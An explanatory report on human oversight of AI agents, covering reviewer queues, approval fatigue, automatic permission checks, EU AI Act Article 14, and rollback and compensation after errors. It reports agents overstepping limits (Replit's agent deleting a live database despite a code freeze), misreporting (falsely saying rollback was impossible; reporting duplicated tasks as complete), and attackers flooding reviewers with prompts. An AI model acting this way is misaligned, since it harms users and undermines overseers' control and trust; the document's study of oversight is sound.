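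The sample provides even less evidence about gates, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. Human review might look more useful in a sample of agents that send payments or delete records.

### How often deployed agents stop for people

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems (about 41 of 60) took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The survey received 306 responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, and only 60 of those answered this question. The claim that 68% of practitioners limit agents to ten steps before human intervention comes from this survey, but the 68% is a share of deployed systems, not of practitioners.

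With 60 systems, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 56% to 80%. Those who responded between July and October 2025 came largely from the researchers' own events and professional networks. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

The question was how many steps an agent takes before a user intervenes, so the figure also doesn't show that 68% of systems have a ten-step limit. An agent that answers a question after six steps and waits for the next question would presumably be included in the 68%. Some limits are deliberate, though, and the teams interviewed attributed them to difficult problems, unpredictable planning and the need for quick responses.

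Few comparable figures exist for agents that do longer tasks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a vendor's case study of its own system, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of 2. People mostly steered, clarified and reviewed. The codebase whose requests needed more cycles of work had slightly fewer interventions (2.6 compared with 3), so longer work did not necessarily mean more interventions.

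Stopping an agent every ten steps limits how much it can build on a mistake but is a crude way to prevent one. In *Failure as a Process*, decisive errors came so early and the windows for fixing them were so short that a person who first looked at step 10 would often be too late to save the run.

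## How many exceptions people can review, and how well

Every gate and trigger sends cases to a limited number of people. If cases arrive faster than those people can decide them, the decisions come too late to help. Reviewers can keep up by reading less carefully, but then they miss errors, and a dashboard that counts closed cases won't show those misses.

### Why waits grow so quickly near full capacity

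Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and its rules send 10% of those calls to a person. That produces 100 review requests an hour. Four reviewers who average two minutes per request can handle 120 an hour, so they seem to have time to spare.

The standard queue model, known as Erlang C, assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If λ requests arrive each hour and each of *c* reviewers can complete μ, the mean wait in hours is

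*W* = *C* / (*c*μ − λ)

where *C* is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. With 100 requests an hour, *C* is 66% and the spare capacity, *c*μ − λ, is 20 requests an hour. The mean wait is then 0.66/20 hours, or about 2 minutes. With 115 requests, *C* is 91% and the spare capacity is only 5, so the mean wait is about 11 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of tool calls sent for review | Reviewers' time in use | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
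|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8% | 67% | 34 s | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 83% | 2 min | 2% |
| 110 | 11% | 92% | 5 min | 16% |
| 115 | 11.5% | 96% | 11 min | 40% |
| 118 | 11.8% | 98% | 29 min | 69% |

Waits rise this sharply because requests come in bunches, and reviewers can clear a bunch only with the capacity they have left after handling new requests. A backlog of ten takes about half an hour to clear when 100 requests arrive each hour, but two hours when 115 do, and by then another bunch has probably arrived. Real waits may be longer than the model's, because one broken tool can make many agents ask for help at once.

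In the timing condition, the wait is *Q* and the two-minute review is *A*. These agents take a step every three minutes, so *Q* + *A* is just over one step at 100 requests an hour and more than four at 115. The median fix window in *Failure as a Process* was one step. A trigger that sends slightly more requests can therefore make reviewers too late to catch many of the errors they might otherwise have caught.

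If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the wait instead reduces how much the agents get done. At 115 requests an hour, about 21 of the 50 agents would be in the queue under the model. This is an overestimate because waiting agents send no further requests, but the real queue would be shorter only because the agents were getting less done.

These agents are also slow. At the Turner run's pace, 50 agents would make more than 13,000 calls an hour, and four reviewers could review 0.9% of them. Reviewing only irreversible actions, which were 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's data, would take nearly 90% of the reviewers' time.

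Adding a reviewer helps a lot when requests arrive almost as fast as the team can handle them. At 115 requests an hour, a fifth reviewer would cut the wait from 11 minutes to under one. But two minutes may be too little time to review a difficult case. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer at a bank may have to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of the field. They compare the job to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

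### Why people approve bad requests

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Vigilance decline* is the gradual loss of the ability to notice rare problems during long periods of monitoring. *Approval fatigue* is inattention caused by too many requests. When someone approves a bad command, it is often hard to tell which of these is the cause, because the person may have trusted the agent, been tired or not read the command.

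The largest experiment on agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

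Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own, and Anthropic was studying its own product, whose automatic check did much better than they did. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6%.

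Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. But many users have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

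In Anthropic's usage study, experienced users interrupted the agent nearly twice as often as beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which seems too dismissive. But a user may interrupt to add a detail or change the request, so the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors.

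Prompts may also omit information that reviewers need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of the software practitioners studied checked the file named in a request and 25.2% focused on the command or title, but neither habit would help much in judging a setup script.

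### Careful checking that still misses the error

Many people in the studies so far hardly looked at what they were reviewing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people who did. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the test despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the test did not guarantee the code was correct.

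Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have given little warning of these misses.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so lack of effort alone doesn't explain the misses. In 40, they tested something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, since the balance should be zero.

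Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair. But if a proper review takes roughly ten minutes, the four reviewers in the queue example could handle about 24 requests an hour instead of 120.

People can be more cautious than this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants faced web pages designed to manipulate them, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page, so this caution may not help when the agent does what they expect.

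### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore see the problem as going beyond badly designed prompts. Their premises have very different kinds of support.

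| Premise | Support in the paper | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make costly mistakes that advance testing and checks of the output can't all catch, so people must supervise them as they run | Reported incidents, and the argument that nobody can list every action an agent might take | Evidence that the mistakes happen; the need for live supervision is an inference |
| Supervision demands more attention and memory than current interfaces support | Interviews with developers and users' own accounts | Early evidence from small samples |
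| People under this load make quick judgements and defer to the system | Decades of research on automation, with a few studies of agents | Strong evidence for automation in general |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision needs | Studies of skill loss and critical thinking, including one of brain activity in essay writers | Suggestive evidence, mostly from other uses of AI |
| Careless approvals enter training data and teach agents to be easy to approve | Research on models that flatter their users | Hypothesis |
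| Developers and employers must therefore protect reviewers' attention and skills | The premises above | Position |

The second premise draws on work such as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often made the same assumption about tests. The third premise lacked direct evidence from agents, and Anthropic's experiment, published in the same month as the position paper, provides some.

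The claim about degradation depends on the fourth premise, which needs more evidence. The premise develops what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who rated their own programming skill higher were better at detecting defects. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports the idea that reviewers need programming skill, but it can't show that using agents erodes it. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months.

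Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning. After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three solutions had done, their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Previous experience with agents had no measurable effect, perhaps because people rarely get such clear feedback in ordinary use.

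A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but doubt they are enough, since explanations can be wrong and a tired reviewer may not read them. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

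### Whether fewer interruptions improve review

Anthropic instead concludes from the same weaknesses that, if people approve nearly everything, it makes sense to ask them less often and let software make the routine decisions. In August 2026 it made this approach the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

In this "auto mode", fixed rules let harmless actions through and a model checks the rest. If the model blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an early test on 10,000 real tool calls, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the 50 agents in the queue example would have about four mistaken blocks an hour, and most would never reach a person.

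The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers stopped 13.6%. It did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

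This is good evidence for taking routine decisions away from people, but there is less evidence that they then make the remaining decisions better. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently engage with some questions. However, a user may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, and the 39% rejection rate is weak evidence of how many bad plans users approve.

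*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests this more directly. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing on social media that the user was travelling.

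| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant's own standing rules, set beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

The model removed eight harmless requests from the 18 and kept all seven that deserved a refusal, so the share worth refusing rose from 39% to 70%. Yet participants who saw the shorter list blocked no more of those seven than people who saw everything. The test may have been too short for fewer prompts to help, because 18 requests are unlikely to tire anyone.

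Standing rules did worse, with a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than that of approving every action, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. The rules also did not clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

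The consequences were imaginary, and some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which every participant with an "ask" rule for outgoing messages allowed. Even so, halving the number of prompts won't necessarily double the care people take with the rest. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly finds, in simulations with an assumed rate of fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

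Mitchell and colleagues don't defend constant approval either. They call expert attention scarce and suggest letting agents act alone within set limits and grouping related actions for a single review. The remaining disagreement is about what happens to people who are rarely needed. If software handles every easy case, reviewers see only the hard ones and get little practice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This requires a measure of reliability other than the approval rate, because a reviewer who approves everything will make any agent look reliable.

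### Remedies for poor review

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies, most of them from other kinds of automation. Few have had a proper test with people supervising agents.

**Limits on interruptions.** A cap on prompts protects reviewers from fatigue and from flooding, in which an attacker sends requests until someone approves one. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding always worked without a cap and still worked 45% to 60% of the time with one. Requests above the cap have to stay blocked. Otherwise, an attacker could reach the cap and then get further requests through without review.

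People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record a decision before they see the agent's. Anthropic's automatic check follows a similar principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad decision. It did worse on real cases when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results.

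But if recording a decision adds 30 seconds to a two-minute review, the four reviewers can handle only 96 requests an hour. With 100 arriving each hour, the queue would grow all day, so it would be better to reserve this step for decisions that could do serious harm. For those, the reviewer should also see what the existing tests don't check, since many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* tested the wrong thing.

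**Planted test cases.** An employer can put known errors into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches, as Anthropic's vendor did. The harness must block any test request that a reviewer approves. If 2% of 100 hourly requests are tests, each of four reviewers sees about four in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss all four in 0.2% of shifts, while one who catches 14% would miss all four in more than half. Four tests can therefore reveal a collapse in attention, but they are far too few to rank good reviewers.

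Planted errors might also keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the effect may be much smaller. If the effect is real, a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly, and occasional planted errors won't sustain their attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

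**Breaks and rotation.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to try shorter sessions, although the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Regularly rotating reviewers into the underlying work should help preserve their skills. Breaks and rotation both take people away from the queue, so a team already at 96% of capacity can't add them without hiring.

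**Authority to stop.** A reviewer who finds an error must be able to refuse the action without being punished for the delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. Reviewers paid per closed case have a reason to approve, because a refusal usually takes longer to explain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that reviewers need meaningful alternatives. A choice between approving an action and abandoning the whole task hardly provides them.

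### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness but probably not most coding agents. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) summarises the duty as oversight that matches the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand and monitor it, intervene, override it and decline to use it. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to interpret and reverse its output, and to stay alert to automation bias.

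The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum wait. A company could give its reviewers every power on the list, and they could still catch only one dangerous command in seven. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental load and whether the system recovers. A company that recorded its queue times and its reviewers' results on planted errors would have direct evidence on at least two of these measures before the duty applies.

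## Stopping, undoing and correcting after an exception

Catching an error doesn't repair it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, something flagged a deviation in 29 (31%). The flag came from the erring agent or its coordinator in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. Of the 34 responses to a suspected problem, four removed part of the wrong state and the other 30 removed none.

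The typical response was a new plan based on the same false belief. In the Turner run, that might have meant sending a reminder to the same wrong colleague.

The possible responses to an error do very different things.

| Response | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the agent for now | The error, its effects and any requests already on their way |
| Ending the run | Stops this run for good | The effects, half-finished work and stored notes that a later run may read |
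| Rollback | Restores an earlier saved state | Anything outside the saved state, and often the cause of the error |
| Compensation | Offsets an effect with a new action | The original event and whatever followed from it |
| Correcting the belief or plan | Changes what the agent does next | Everything it has already done |

A full repair usually requires several of these. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always roll back an agent's beliefs by cutting its record short, but can only partly undo changes in the outside world.

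### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new subscription and cancels the old one first. If someone ends the run at that point, the customer has no subscription.

A bug in the agent's own code can interrupt its work in the same way. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code to operate simulated apps. When a block of code failed after some of its changes had gone through, the agent usually rewrote the block and made those changes again. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent did harm as it carried on (an estimated 24.6% after weighting, 95% interval 15.6 to 34.4). In 20 cases it repeated an action that had already worked, in four it deleted the user's existing data, and in six it made a new wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the harm was still there when the run ended.

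Almost all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and more than half came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the interruption caused all the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product without being interrupted.

A person who pauses an agent can at least choose when to do it. The harness can help by marking which actions belong together, so that a pause takes effect only once the agent has finished or undone the whole group. If the next action would be harmful, the harness should stop the agent immediately and record what is unfinished.

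### How far restoring a saved state helps

Wang and colleagues judged that in 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's own state doesn't change.

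Nobody reran these agents, so the figure of 56 may be slightly too pessimistic. In the *MASIF* replays, some failed runs succeeded the second time without any correction. But rerunning an agent and hoping for a better result is a poor recovery plan, particularly when the agent will read the same defective brief again.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also erases its record of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together but carries over information from earlier attempts. Someone has to choose that information carefully, because *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that claims about the abandoned attempt can become false. If an operator rolled back the wrong-directory run to step 2, the lesson "check that the move worked" would still be useful, but a note that the pages were finished would be wrong.

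Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is undoing the action has the power to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. A payment fails the third as soon as the money arrives.

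Even a successful restore can do damage if other people have kept working. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the saved file erased whatever a second writer had added after the agent's edit. Merging the saved and current versions kept the second writer's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

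When restoration is impossible, compensation may still work. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. The order matters. For example, an agent that opened an account and moved money into it has to move the money out before closing the account. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such designs assume a compensating action exists, but there is none for a secret that someone has already read.

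### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose the harness saves an agent's state at step 10, the agent pays an invoice at step 12 and the run crashes at step 15. Restoring the state from step 10 removes the payment from the agent's record, but the supplier still has the money. Because its record shows the invoice as unpaid, the agent pays it again. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

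Payment services often guard against this with an *idempotency key*, an identifier attached to each request. The service acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the stored result. An ordinary program can resend its saved request with the same key, but an agent writes the request again from scratch and may generate a new key. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment in which a new key was generated in 29 of 66 recoveries.

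A payment can also go out twice without any rollback. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services that sometimes failed to answer. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the stronger models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way at the time of the check, they found no sign of the action and duplicated it in 56% of cases.

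Waiting before the check helped less when delays were unpredictable. With a wait of up to an hour, 16% of cases still ended in a duplicate, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%.

In Trofimov and Novikov's pilot of 17 cases, keys did not detectably reduce harm because gpt-oss-20b gave repeated actions new keys. Li's models were mostly stronger and had to retry a single call instead of rewriting a block of code, which probably explains much of why keys worked better there. After a rollback, though, even a strong model may no longer have the old key in its record.

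It is therefore safer for the harness to assign one key to each intended action and store it where a rollback can't erase it. Deriving the key from the request's content is less reliable. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that keys derived this way would have matched every harmful action in at most 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, such keys would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

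### Forty wrong refunds

Suppose a furniture retailer refunds its $50 delivery fee if a delivery is late by at least one day for business customers or three days for private customers. An agent misreads the policy and stores a note that applies the one-day rule to everyone. Over eight hours it issues 200 refunds at a steady rate, 40 of them wrong. Each refund waits in a queue for two hours before the money leaves. A manager then notices one of the wrong refunds.

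The retailer should first freeze refunds at the payment tool, because pausing the agent would not stop the 50 refunds already in the queue or other agents that have read the same note. The agent can keep answering questions about deliveries, as long as it doesn't promise anyone money.

The manager knows of only one wrong refund. To find the others, the retailer should list every refund made since the agent wrote the note and check each against the original policy. Software can do this quickly because the rule depends only on the type of customer and the length of the delay. The list should come from the payment service because agents don't reliably report their own duplicates. In Li's tests, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something.

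Ten of the 40 wrong refunds are still in the queue, so the retailer can cancel them and save $500. The other 30 have already cost it $1,500. Restoring that morning's database would not recover that money, and it would erase the records of all 150 refunds paid so far, including 120 correct ones.

The retailer could instead ask the 30 customers to pay the money back. If half agree, it recovers $750. Asking takes ten minutes of staff time per customer, which costs $300 in total at $60 an hour, so the retailer gains $450. Losing three customers worth $150 each would cancel out that gain, and these customers have already had a late delivery. A manager might reasonably let them keep the money.

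The retailer also has to correct the note before the agent resumes. If someone deletes it instead, the agent will read the policy again and may misread it the same way. The new note should state both limits and link to the policy. Wang and colleagues propose recording each stored fact's source and the conclusions that depend on it, which would help the retailer find other notes based on the mistake. The agent should also start with a fresh history, because the 40 wrong refunds in the old one could lead it to make more.

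Finally, the retailer can test the agent on private customers whose deliveries were one, two and three days late, then let it resume under a limit. A person could check the next 20 refunds before they go out. At its old rate, the agent would process that many in less than an hour. One refund in five was wrong before. If the agent were still making the same mistake as often, the chance of 20 correct refunds in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A clean batch would therefore be good evidence that this error is gone, but little evidence about rarer ones.

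### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands when its database queries came back empty, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It deleted a live database that held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had not realised that the test version of the app used the same database.

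The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". SFist (2025) reports that Replit also confirmed the restoration. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say how many records came back. A saved copy made the deletion reversible, so the greater danger was that Lemkin might believe the agent and not try a rollback.

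The rollback itself could have erased good work done since the checkpoint, along with the agent's record of what it had done. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every later change, including the user's edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. SaaStr doesn't mention any such loss.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company had started to separate test databases from live ones automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the two run on different infrastructure. SaaStr lists three other changes: restoring with one click, a planning mode in which the agent can't change code or data, and agent access to Replit's documentation.

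The separation is probably the most important change, because it limits what the agent can reach even when it ignores instructions. Access to the documentation addresses the false belief about rollbacks, though users should still check such claims themselves. SaaStr noted that the planning mode did not seem to truly enforce a code freeze, the instruction the agent had ignored.

### Holding actions before they take effect

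The two-hour queue in the refund example is a form of *delayed commitment*, in which an action waits before it takes effect and anyone with the right powers can cancel it in the meantime. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, puts outward actions in an outbox, and checks them before releasing them.

Unlike an approval gate, a simple queue releases an action if nobody objects. This suits actions too small to review one by one, but a large payment still needs a gate. A queue only helps if someone or something is looking for errors while the actions wait.

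If an action can't be undone after release, the hold has to be longer than it takes to detect the error, reach a person and cancel. In the refund example, the agent issued its first wrong refunds almost eight hours before the manager noticed. A nine-hour hold would have saved the whole $2,000, but it would have made 160 customers wait nine hours for money they were owed.

Holding actions delays a task more when each action depends on the one before. If an agent sends five unrelated emails, a ten-minute hold on each delays the task by about ten minutes. If each email depends on the reply to the previous one, the holds add 50 minutes. Chen and colleagues report "modest approval and latency overhead" for Cordon, but a task with many dependent actions could be much slower.

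The agent must also be able to see the queue. If it looks for a refund in the payment records and finds nothing, it may issue another, just as Li's agents repeated requests that were still on their way.

### What a handover must contain

Li's agents could also call a simulated operator, who knew what every uncertain request had done. When the stronger models couldn't check for themselves, they called the operator in 87% of the cases where a faulty request had taken effect. They duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with 28% when they could check a fully up-to-date record. A real operator wouldn't know everything the simulated one did, so the handover record has to include as much of that information as possible.

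| What the record should contain | In the refund case | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The original request or rule | The two limits for late deliveries | The policy, rather than the agent's note |
| What has changed outside the agent | 150 refunds paid | The payment service |
| What is pending, and until when | 50 queued refunds, some due within minutes | The queue |
| What has an unknown outcome | Any refund request that timed out | The harness's log, compared with the payment service |
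| The suspected error and where it has spread | The one-day note and every agent that read it | The record of sources |
| What can be undone, and by whom | Staff can cancel queued refunds and ask customers to repay the rest | The services' documentation |
| What anyone has already tried | The freeze on refunds | The harness's log |
| The decision needed | Whether to ask 30 customers for their money back | The person in charge of refunds |

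The pending actions should come first because only they have a deadline. The record can include the agent's explanation as a clue to what it believed, but Lemkin's experience shows why nobody should rely on it to determine what can be undone.

The agent needs a similar record when the person hands the work back. If the manager has cancelled ten refunds but the agent's history still lists them as issued, the agent will tell those customers that their money is on the way.
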